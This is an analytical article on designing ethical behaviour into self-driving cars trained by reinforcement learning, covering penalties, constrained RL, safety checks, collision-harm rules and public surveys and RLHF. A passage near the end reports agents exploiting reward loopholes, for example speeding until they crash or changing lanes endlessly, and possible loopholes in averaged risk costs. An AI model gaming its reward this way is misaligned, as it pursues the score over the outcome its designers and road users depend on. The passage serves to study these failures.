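| Method | What the designer sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The weight of risk against progress | Enough progress outweighs any risk |
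| Constrained RL | A limit on risk | The limit usually applies to an average |
| Separate objectives | A choice among several trained driving policies | Someone still has to weigh risk against time |
| Fixed safety check | A test for each action | The test relies on a model of traffic, and sometimes no action passes |

Designers can write the risk-sharing rule themselves or, as in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), have the car learn it from people's judgements of collisions.

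### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty for risk from the reward. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025) did this in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a car in the CARLA simulator with four weighted terms:

reward = w₁ × injury + w₂ × passenger risk + w₃ × damage + w₄ × progress

The first three terms are negative. The injury term grows with impact speed and is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, while the passenger term penalises harsh braking and sharp steering. The learned part is a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each available action. The car has nine actions, such as braking while turning left, and takes the one with the highest estimated return.

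The group tested the car at a junction with broken traffic lights, next to a cyclist who swerved into its lane, and on a street where a child ran out after a ball. It hit the child and the cyclist less hard than cars trained mainly for progress. When it could not avoid a collision at the junction, it often had a side impact with another vehicle rather than hitting pedestrians or cyclists. The paper describes these comparisons without giving collision rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Side impacts are also dangerous for the people inside a car, as Davnall's figures show, so protecting the pedestrians may have put people in the vehicles at greater risk.

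The car's caution also created dangers. It sometimes braked so abruptly that a following driver might have hit it, and Vakili and colleagues warn that it might stop in the middle of a junction, where human drivers would not expect it to. Vakili and colleagues had tuned the four weights by hand through trial and error, a method that Knox and colleagues criticise.

An older idea was to derive the penalties from ordinary human behaviour, so that designers would not have to think of every situation in advance. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how likely the learner was to take an action with how likely a person was to take it. The learner lost reward for favouring an action that people almost never take, and gained reward for an action that people nearly always take but it had neglected. The size of the adjustment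 depended on how far the two patterns of behaviour differed overall:

difference = Σ P(learner takes a) × log [P(learner takes a) ÷ P(person takes a)]

The sum runs over all available actions a, and it is zero when the learner and the person behave alike. Ethics shaping is meant to change the best driving policy, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell designed their form of reward shaping to leave it unchanged.

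In one experiment, a simulated car drove on a busy road where injured cats, standing in for injured people, lay in some of the lanes. The reward function penalised hitting cars but not cats. With ethics shaping, the car hit far fewer cats and collided with other cars about as often as before. In another experiment, ethics shaping led the car to rescue more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though it earned slightly less reward because it had to change lanes to reach them.

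However, Wu and Lin generated the human data with a program whose rule put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars, and the learner picked up that priority. The experiment therefore could not show whether recordings of real drivers contain a usable moral rule. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, so if most drivers speed, it would count speeding as normal.

With all these penalties, the result depends heavily on a weight chosen by hand, which is why *SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training driving models inside a learned simulation, avoids a fixed penalty. A fixed weight also doesn't rule out dangerous paths, since training can still favour one if its reward is high enough.

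### How constrained RL works

Constrained RL replaces the weight with a limit. At each step the car receives a reward, for things such as progress and comfort, and separately a cost, such as the risk to other people. If G(π) is the expected return of driving policy π, C(π) its expected total cost, and η (eta) the limit, the problem is:

maximise G(π), subject to C(π) ≤ η

Ordinary RL can maximise only a single number. The usual solution is to combine the two with a Lagrange multiplier λ (lambda), a number that cannot be negative:

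L(π, λ) = G(π) − λ × (C(π) − η)

Take any driving policy and pick the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the driving policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ pushes L down without end. If it keeps to the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value comes from setting λ to zero, which leaves G(π). The driving policy that does best on this test is therefore the one with the highest return among those that keep to the limit:

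max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)]

In practice, training alternates between the two. While λ is fixed, the car learns by ordinary RL with a reward of (reward − λ × cost). The algorithm then measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier, where α is a small step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − η))

The multiplier rises when the car exceeds the risk limit, so the penalty for risk increases, and falls when the car is safer than the limit requires, so progress counts for more.

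Suppose a car can drive down a street fast, for a return of 10 and a risk cost of 0.9, at medium speed, for 9 and 0.5, or slowly, for 7 and 0.2. The limit on risk cost is 0.6 and α is 1. With λ at zero, the car drives fast and exceeds the limit by 0.3, so λ rises by 0.3 each round. After nine rounds λ is 2.7, and the car slows to medium speed, which now scores 9 − 1.35 = 7.65, compared with 7.57 for driving fast. Its risk cost is then 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 each round until driving fast scores higher again, and the cycle repeats. With a fixed penalty weight of 2, the car would have kept driving fast and exceeding the risk limit.

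The multiplier settles around 2.5, which is the average return lost per unit of tightening in the risk limit. Tightening the limit from 0.6 to 0.5 would therefore lower the average return by 0.25. A designer who sets a limit should check the multiplier after training. If it is very low, the car could be much safer with hardly any loss of time, and there may be little justification for leaving the limit where it is.

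The example also shows two known problems. First, the car meets the limit only on average, and in about one round in four it drives fast, with a cost of 0.9. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on the total cost of a drive can leave single moments unsafe. An average over many drives can hide even more. If 99 drives have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 60, the average is exactly 0.6. Second, the multiplier lags behind the car's behaviour, so training can swing between too little caution and too much.

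One remedy is to have a network calculate a separate multiplier for each situation, so that risk is penalized more heavily beside a school than on an empty road. This can make the swings worse, because the network also assigns high multipliers to safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the multiplier adjusts. They report better safety and higher returns than earlier methods.

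Unavoidable collisions are a problem for any limit on the risk cost, because the multiplier keeps rising when the car cannot stay within the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines RL with a conventional planner, uses the multiplier as a sign of how safe a situation is and treats very large values as infinite. If each situation has its own multiplier, a designer may want it to rise this way, because the car then ignores progress and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. A single multiplier shared by all situations would make the car overcautious even on safe roads.

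### Who sets the limit

In *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2022) ask who should decide which manoeuvre is most acceptable when a car has to collide. With constrained RL, someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable in ordinary driving. In principle, a public body could set that limit and leave the rest of the reward function to engineers. This would be much harder with a penalty, because its effect depends on every other term in the reward.

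In practice, researchers choose the limits. Li and Okhrin tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, without deriving them from accident statistics or public consultation. The numbers also have no meaning outside their system, because they depend on how the cost is weighted. The cost adds the average risk, the inequality of risk and the worst possible harm, each multiplied by 3.33, so halving those weights would make the same limit twice as lenient.

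The discount factor matters for cost limits as well as crash penalties. A limit of 0.6 allows a steady cost of 0.006 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.03, five times as much, with a factor of 0.95. For a regulator to understand a limit, designers would have to state it in a form such as expected serious injuries per million kilometres, separately for each group of road users.

Designers can also postpone the choice. In the street example, they could train all three driving policies and show the public body the travel time and risk under each. The Tartu network drives differently depending on the coefficients it receives, which suggests that one network could provide the whole range of policies. The public body could then see the effects of a limit before choosing it, but it would still have to decide how much delay a reduction in risk is worth.

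Keeping the objectives separate could also help crash investigators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that constrained systems usually train two value functions, one to predict future reward and one to predict future cost. After a crash, an investigator could look up how much risk the system had predicted, separately from comfort or progress.

### Limiting the risk to everyone

Li and Okhrin's system, EthicAR, is the most direct test so far of a risk-sharing rule in constrained RL. Up to ten times a second, the learned part chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning horizon of at most two seconds. Conventional software then computes a smooth path and steers the car along it.

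For each planned path, the system estimates the risk to the car and to the people around it, using Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula. It first checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other party's outline at its predicted position. If so, the probability of a collision is

P = e^(−D² ÷ 2)

where D is the distance between the two, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. P is 1 when they coincide, 0.61 when D is 1 and 0.14 when D is 2. Where the outlines do not overlap, P is zero. As the formula stands, then, a path that misses a cyclist's predicted position by ten centimetres carries no risk at all.

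The three terms of the risk cost come from Geisslinger's planner. The cost leaves out responsibility and gives cyclists and pedestrians no extra weight. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car itself.

The cost was close to zero most of the time, with rare spikes, so the car had little to learn from. RL systems of this kind store past steps in a memory and learn from random samples of them. Li and Okhrin made the system replay some steps more often than others, according to how far the outcome differed from the prediction:

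priority = w_r × |error in predicted reward| + w_c × |error in predicted cost|

The weights shift towards the larger error, by up to five to one. The system therefore repeatedly replays near misses that it had not predicted. This could teach it that roads are more dangerous than they are, so a correction reduces the influence of each oversampled step.

They trained the car on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. Training lasted 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 42 hours of driving, compared with 630 years for one of the Tartu models. The table gives the average estimated risk on a scale from 0 to 1. For versions with a limit, the results are for the strictest one, 0.6. All versions except the first and last counted risk to everyone.

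| Training | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Risk cost as a penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Constrained, without memory of recent observations | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Constrained, without extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Full system | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Full system, selfish version | 0.041 | 0.099 |

The full system reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the car that had no risk cost. In one test, it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with queuing traffic in the opposite lane, while the other versions tried to squeeze past. In another, a driver turned into its path from a side road. The full system gave way even though it had right of way, while two of the other versions crashed.

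The table does not show that a limit is better than a penalty. Without the extra replay or the memory, the constrained versions put others at slightly more risk than the simple penalty did. In the training results published for a limit of 1.0, only the full system brought its cost within the limit. The comparison also includes three limits but apparently only one penalty weight, and a heavier penalty might have done as well as the full system. These results suggest that a limit works only if the car's training includes enough dangerous situations to learn from.

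Li and Okhrin also conclude that considering other people made the car itself safer, but this was true only with the two stricter limits. With the loosest limit, the selfish version put its own car at less risk (0.025 against 0.031). The selfish version's results are also erratic. Tightening the limit on the car's own risk from 1.0 to 0.75 should have lowered that risk, but it rose from 0.025 to 0.044. Differences of one or two hundredths may therefore be due to chance in training.

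The reward function needed the limit because its penalty for hitting a pedestrian is small. Keeping to the desired speed earns 0.7 units per step of the planned path, and hitting a pedestrian subtracts 15. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, like the simulator's steps, the penalty equals the reward for about two seconds of driving at the desired speed. That is far too low by the standards of Knox and colleagues' checks, so the risk cost has to make up for it.

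The largest simplification is in how the system predicts the movements of pedestrians and cyclists. A trained network predicts the future positions of vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists the system takes the path they followed in the recording and adds random noise. It therefore predicts that a pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the recording will wait, so driving past quickly adds no risk cost. On a real street, some pedestrians who look the same would step out. The car could learn this only from recordings in which somebody did, and 1,300 scenes probably contain very few. Li and Okhrin also assume that the car detects everyone accurately, and they name proper predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as a next step.

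### A fixed check around the learned part

Neither a penalty nor a limit in training guarantees what the car will do in a particular emergency. A fixed check acts while the car is driving. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a safety layer that corrects the network's chosen action as little as possible:

choose the action a closest to the network's action, subject to g × a + c ≤ limit

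Here c is the latest cost and g is an estimate of how much the action would add to it. If the network proposes strong acceleration and only mild acceleration keeps the predicted cost within the limit, the car accelerates mildly. But g is learned, so the check is only as accurate as g. In an unavoidable collision, there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

### How hard the middle vehicle should brake

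Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, designed a check that still works when every option ends in a collision. In their scenario, three vehicles drive in a line and communicate by radio. The first meets an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can, and the other two start braking after a short delay. The last vehicle also brakes fully, so only the middle one can choose how to brake.

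Davnall argues that full braking is nearly always the right answer for a single vehicle, but it can cause a crash when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose three vehicles are travelling in a line at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 10 metres apart. The first and last can brake at 6 m/s² and the middle one at 8 m/s². The middle vehicle reacts after 0.5 seconds and the last after 0.8 seconds.

The first vehicle stops in 33.3 metres, so the middle one has 43.3 metres to stop before hitting it. The last vehicle needs 49.3 metres to stop, so the middle one must travel at least 39.3 metres to avoid being hit from behind. With full braking, the middle vehicle stops after 35 metres, and the last one hits it at a closing speed of about 24 km/h. If the middle vehicle brakes at 6.4 m/s² instead, it stops after 41.3 metres and nobody collides.

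When no braking pattern avoids a collision, Wang and colleagues try to minimise the total harm to all three vehicles. If vehicles A and B collide at closing speed v, and m is mass, then

harm to A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × v²

The formula for B is the same with the masses exchanged, so the lighter vehicle suffers more. The two fractions add up to 1, so the total harm in a collision is v², whatever the masses. Because speed is squared, two collisions at 3 m/s count as 18 and one at 6 m/s counts as 36. A vehicle following this rule may therefore accept two low-speed collisions to avoid one high-speed one.

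An earlier method by the same group calculates the single constant braking force that causes the least total harm. RL can do better because it can vary the braking from moment to moment. In one test, the middle vehicle accelerated before braking fully, closing the gap to a faster vehicle ahead to gain distance from the one behind. The reward function penalised collisions according to closing speed. It also penalised short distances and jerky control, and gave a bonus for stopping without a crash.

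The researchers then combined the two methods. When an emergency begins, the middle vehicle calculates the lowest harm possible with constant braking, simulates what its learned driving policy would do, and follows whichever has the lower predicted harm. They tested this with two common learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, in 10,000 random emergencies with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 metres.

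| Braking by the middle vehicle | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 94% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85% | 9.9 |
| Combined method, SAC | 59% | 5.7 |
| Combined method, PPO | 60% | 5.6 |

Most of the reduction in harm came from the constant-braking formula, which involves no learning. RL contributed more to avoiding collisions.

A second test shows why the group did not rely on RL alone. They deliberately used a driving policy that had not finished training. On its own, it crashed in 75% of runs, against 85% for the best constant braking, but its crashes were worse, so its average harm was higher, at 12.2 against 9.9. The combined method did better than both, crashing in 60% of runs with an average harm of 7.4.

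This is a good use of a fixed check because the comparison works even when both options are bad. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism provably safe, but it guarantees only that predicted harm is no higher than with constant braking. The prediction may be wrong if the road is wet or the vehicle behind misreports its braking strength. The gaps of 5 to 10 metres are also very short, equal to a quarter to half a second of driving at 20 m/s. A vehicle that kept further back would seldom face the choice.

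### Whether the middle vehicle's occupants may bear more risk

By the group's formula, minimising total harm seldom requires much sacrifice from the people in the middle vehicle. They are involved in every collision, and if all three vehicles have the same mass, they always suffer half the total harm, so minimising the total also minimises the harm to them. The simulated vehicles weighed 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9 tonnes, so the people in the middle one suffered 45% of the harm in a front collision and 52% in a rear one, and their interests still nearly matched those of everyone involved.

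The conflict arises when the vehicles' masses differ. Suppose a 1.5-tonne car can either hit a 13.5-tonne truck in front at 4 m/s or let a car of equal mass hit it from behind at 5 m/s. Hitting the truck causes a total harm of 16, of which the car's occupants bear 14.4. The rear collision causes a total harm of 25, of which they bear 12.5. Under the rule, the car hits the truck. Compared with the rear collision, this increases the harm to its occupants by 1.9 and to the truck driver by 1.6, but reduces the harm to the people in the car behind by 12.5.

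A defender of the rule can argue that the occupants lose little, others gain a lot, and everyone is sometimes the driver behind. The occupants might reply that the driver behind was following too closely, but giving less weight to that driver's harm would change the car's choice only if the reduction exceeded 72%. The truck driver, who did nothing to create the danger, may have the better objection. Under Evans and colleagues' limit on endangering uninvolved people, the car could not choose to hit the truck. A cap on the extra risk to occupants would also prevent a light car from sacrificing them in more extreme cases, and passengers could know about the cap before they got in.

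The learning algorithm also affected who was exposed to risk. With the same reward function and in the same emergency, the vehicle trained with PPO kept further from the vehicle behind, while the one trained with SAC kept further from the vehicle in front. Average total harm was almost identical, so a designer comparing only the totals would miss this difference. If it matters who bears the risk, the rule has to specify it, because otherwise a technical choice such as the learning algorithm will determine it.

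### How training fails

The most basic problem is that dangerous events are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer, because most driving contains almost no information about them. For example, Vakili and colleagues' system kept 100,000 steps in memory and learned from 64 at a time. If only one of those steps were dangerous, it would appear in about one batch in 1,560.

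Extra replay helps, but it can only repeat what the car has already encountered. Engineers can also train the car on near misses, which are far more common than crashes and contain much of the same information. According to the University of Michigan (2026), combining near misses with crash data in training can improve safety by up to 90%. To learn a risk-sharing rule, the car also needs examples in which different manoeuvres endanger different people, and these are rarer still. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the car trained with one version of the method had the fewest collisions with vehicles but hit pedestrians or cyclists in 34% of recent training drives, compared with 27% for another version. A single overall collision rate would hide this difference. Delavari and colleagues found that many studies in CARLA leave out pedestrians and cyclists, so the cars in those studies cannot learn to limit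 the risk to them.

Simulated people may also behave unrealistically. The easiest way to fill a simulator with traffic is to replay recordings, but then, as in Geisslinger's tests, nobody reacts to the car. A car trained this way could learn that braking for a child always gets it hit from behind. *DRARL* (2025), which trains cars on situations where a human had to take over, warns that a car's driving can fit one recorded path too closely and become more dangerous.

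Some researchers deliberately use traffic that does not react to the car. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards the car for staying close to the human driver's recorded path, which might no longer make sense as a target if other vehicles reacted to the car. In ordinary traffic, the lack of reactions may make little difference. In *SimScale* (2025), replacing fixed traffic with reactive traffic raised a driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another. Reactions probably matter more for ethical choices, where the car departs from the recording to protect someone. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic caused many collisions once the car left its recorded path. Simulated road users that had learned from human data caused far fewer, but they too did worse in situations unlike their recordings.

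Finally, RL agents exploit loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward, which designers repair by changing the score, from flaws in the simulated world, which they repair by fixing the simulator. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical example of the first kind. A large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. After the researchers reduced it, the cars changed lanes endlessly, so the researchers added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane. Each repair makes sense on its own, but the final reward function depends partly on which loopholes somebody happened to notice.

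A risk cost can have loopholes too. Li and Okhrin's cost averages risk across road users, as Geisslinger's planner does, so adding bystanders who are in no danger lowers it. A crash that ends the drive also prevents any further cost. No one has reported a car exploiting either loophole, but a designer can test for them before training by calculating the cost of a few clearly unacceptable drives.

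## What surveys and human feedback can tell a designer

Whether designers use a penalty, a limit or a fixed check, somebody has to supply the values behind it. One proposal is to take them from the public. Researchers have tried surveys about imagined crashes, whose results a designer could turn into a rule. They have also tried human feedback, in which people compare outcomes and a program learns a reward function from their choices.

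### Approving of a car but not buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports six online surveys in which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan put crash dilemmas to 1,928 US residents in 2015. In the first survey, 76% of people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, which varied the number of pedestrians, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. Most people would therefore probably reject swerving into the wall in Millar's tunnel problem, unless they made an exception because the pedestrian is a child.

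People in the surveys gave ratings instead of a yes or no, so the results do not show what share of them would buy each kind of car. On a scale from 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to save a larger number of pedestrians. In another survey, people divided 100 points between several ways of programming a car. They gave the car that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person would like other people's cars to minimise deaths but wants their own car to protect them.

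A law requiring the sacrifice was unpopular. Average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten lives, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the law could therefore delay a safer technology, though they add that opinions on such a new issue may change.

The questions were about certain death in a crash that a buyer would almost never face. At Schwartz's hypothetical rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles, someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would face one every million years on average. The car's rate of ordinary crashes affects that person's safety far more.

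People may see this when they compare whole cars. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, liability for accidents, personalisation of the algorithm, and whether the car protects its driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protects had no significant effect on average. A lower accident probability made a car much more attractive, as did placing liability on manufacturers or software developers instead of drivers. An average effect near zero can hide opposing preferences, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes did lean towards cars that protect the driver. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the gap in the 2015 ratings would persist when people buy cars.

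### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest survey, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

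The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, age, sex, physical fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated

effect = P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with the opposite attribute)

averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age the effect was 0.49. Since one group always died, the two probabilities should add up to about 1, so visitors spared the younger characters roughly three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

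Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French links. The clusters differed mostly in how strong each preference was. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a strong preference for sparing women. A carmaker using these results would still have to decide whether its cars should behave differently in different countries.

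With so many decisions, random error almost vanishes, but the sample is no more representative than a small one recruited in the same way, because people chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word. The scenes also left out uncertainty, since the car identified every character correctly and everyone it hit died. In Keeling's terms, the game collected moral values and left the probabilities to engineers, which is a reasonable division. But it collected values only for deaths, and a designer also has to weigh broken legs, near misses and lost minutes.

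### Whether people want equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group to save. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to favour either group. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program cars, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Without that option, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when it was available, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

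The third option may have been popular because it alone avoided the word "kill". In a second study, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. When the choice concerned sex, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 84.7% when it concerned social status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

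In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answer that the wording still mattered. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. A designer could describe equal treatment as killing children and old people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Awad and colleagues also point out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

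Their reply includes unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after playing the game, with equality at the midpoint. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equality. Social status was the only factor where the two methods gave clearly different results. Visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the game, but chose equality on the slider.

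The slider data is weaker support than its size suggests. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the game, so people who left it there may have just accepted the default. For at least one factor, only about a third of visitors moved the slider. Awad and colleagues also show the results for only those who moved a given slider, but this excludes people who left it at equality because they agreed with that position.

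The two groups disagree mainly about age. Both groups' data supports ignoring sex, fitness and social status, and both found a preference for saving more people.

A designer who accepts equal treatment must still decide whom the car should hit if it must hit either a man or a woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons, so the car needs a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the options.

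They offered 102 people each of these three rules as an alternative to choosing a victim. People took the impartial option 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Support was 90% when the choice was between a man and a woman and 74% when it was between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% when it was between a child and an elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, 77% and 61% had chosen to treat people of different ages equally. The 41% figure may mean that people like equality less once they see what it requires, although the sample is small.

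Staying on course resembles Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line, so here public opinion and tyre physics support the same action. But the rule is less neutral than it looks, because the car's earlier choices of lane and speed help determine who is in its path. If a designer favours some road users in those choices, keeping the wheel straight at the end will not make the car impartial.

### Judging ordinary traffic

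Surveys about everyday risk may be more useful to a designer than surveys about certain deaths. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. The great majority considered an accident's severity as well as its probability, as Geisslinger's planner does when it calculates risk. Answers hardly differed between countries, and the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues had found disappeared.

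People in all eight countries gave cyclists no priority beyond what their greater vulnerability explained. This is evidence for counting vulnerability once, in the estimate of harm, and against adding a further weight for cyclists. It does not refute Goodall's argument that people who never agreed to a risk deserve extra protection, because an argument about fairness does not depend on how many people accept it.

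People may also care about how a vehicle behaves when nobody is hurt. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) varied three features of minor traffic incidents: the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Professional ethicists judged the incidents in one study and lay people in another. In both, the driver's character had the strongest and most consistent effect on their judgements. The ethicists tended to agree with each other even though they favoured different moral theories.

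Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's goals and driving style can affect people's judgements much as a human driver's character does. If so, people might condemn a car that accelerates aggressively towards a crossing even if it rarely crashes, and a reward function based only on outcomes would not account for this. The extension is plausible, but evidence about drivers with good or bad motives may not apply to a machine. Judgements also changed with the format of the scenarios, sometimes in opposite directions, so a designer should be cautious about results from written descriptions alone.

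### Turning comparisons into a reward

To train a car on people's choices, engineers have to convert them into numbers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every option a score R and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 75% if A's score is 1.1 higher, and 90% if it is 2.2 higher. The Moral Machine's result for age would therefore put the younger person's score about 1.1 higher.

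In a modern system, a network calculates the scores from a description of the situation and the action. For each comparison, the training algorithm computes a loss:

loss = −log P(the option the person chose)

The loss is 0.29 if the network gave the chosen option a probability of 0.75, and 1.39 if it gave that option 0.25. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, so the network's scores come to predict people's choices. RL then uses the scores as a reward. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

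The model cannot distinguish a divided public from a hesitant one. The score is the same whether three-quarters of people are certain that the car should spare the child and the rest are certain that it should not, or everyone leans mildly towards sparing the child and chooses that option 75% of the time. The model also learns only the differences between options that people compared. If every comparison is between two crashes, the scores don't show how a crash compares with a minute's delay. To let the public set the collision penalty, a designer would have to ask people to compare slower, safer drives with faster, riskier ones.

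Three of the Moral Machine's researchers helped develop a related method with Ritesh Noothigattu and others. It estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as age or the number of victims, then combines everyone's weights into one set. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applies the method to 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains how a car could use the combined weights. The car would add up the weighted features of each option and pick the one with the higher total.

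A small example shows why the second paper's title mentions tyranny. Suppose that 51 of 100 voters give a weight of +1 to sparing people who cross legally and the other 49 give it −1. A car that uses the average weight, 0.02, spares the person crossing legally whenever the options are otherwise equal, so the 51 get their way every time. A narrow majority in an election can lose the next vote, but the car's weights stay the same until somebody polls the voters again.

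### A system trained by two raters

In August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University applied RLHF to unavoidable collisions in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. The system could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It could not brake, because it was meant to take over only when braking could no longer prevent a collision. Davnall considers braking almost always the best option even in that situation, but the raters had no chance to prefer it.

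Mbrice and colleagues asked two people from a college population, neither of whom had formally studied ethical theory, to compare pairs of outcomes and pick the more ethical one. The reward gave a weight of 0.7 to a score learned from these choices and 0.3 to fixed safety terms. The system trained with this feedback chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in 42.5% of test cases. When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the system directly on a reward from the simulated environment, that figure peaked at 90.3%.

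Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over actively redirecting harm, and that the system learned ethics "as humans practice it, not as philosophers define it". Their results do not fit this interpretation well, although psychologists have found elsewhere that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction.

After training with feedback, the system never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios:

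| Action | Scenarios where it hits the fewest pedestrians | Chosen after training with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 60 | Yes |
| Swerve left | 100 | Never |
| Swerve right | 40 | Yes |

A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% over the whole set, more than the 42.5% (17 of 40 cases) that the trained system scored on its test. If those 40 cases had the same mix as the full set, 20 called for a left swerve, and the system got all of them wrong. Its 17 correct answers would then all be among the other 20 cases, including at least five of the eight that called for a right swerve. A dislike of redirecting harm does not explain this pattern, because people who feel it should object to swerving right as much as to swerving left.

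The system never swerved left, so it was bound to get half of the scenarios wrong. Mbrice and colleagues say that it departed from minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, in favour of self-sacrifice. But self-sacrifice does not explain the errors, because the measure of accuracy counts only pedestrians. A car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would usually be marked correct.

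A fault in training could produce the same result. The network may have learned an accidental pattern from a small set of comparisons, or the driving policy may have stopped trying left swerves early on. In one caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting to "human preference noise", meaning that the network learned quirks of the data instead of a general preference. Even if the two raters did dislike left swerves, two people are too few to show whether humans in general do. The paper acknowledges this limitation, but it undermines the claim about how humans practise ethics.

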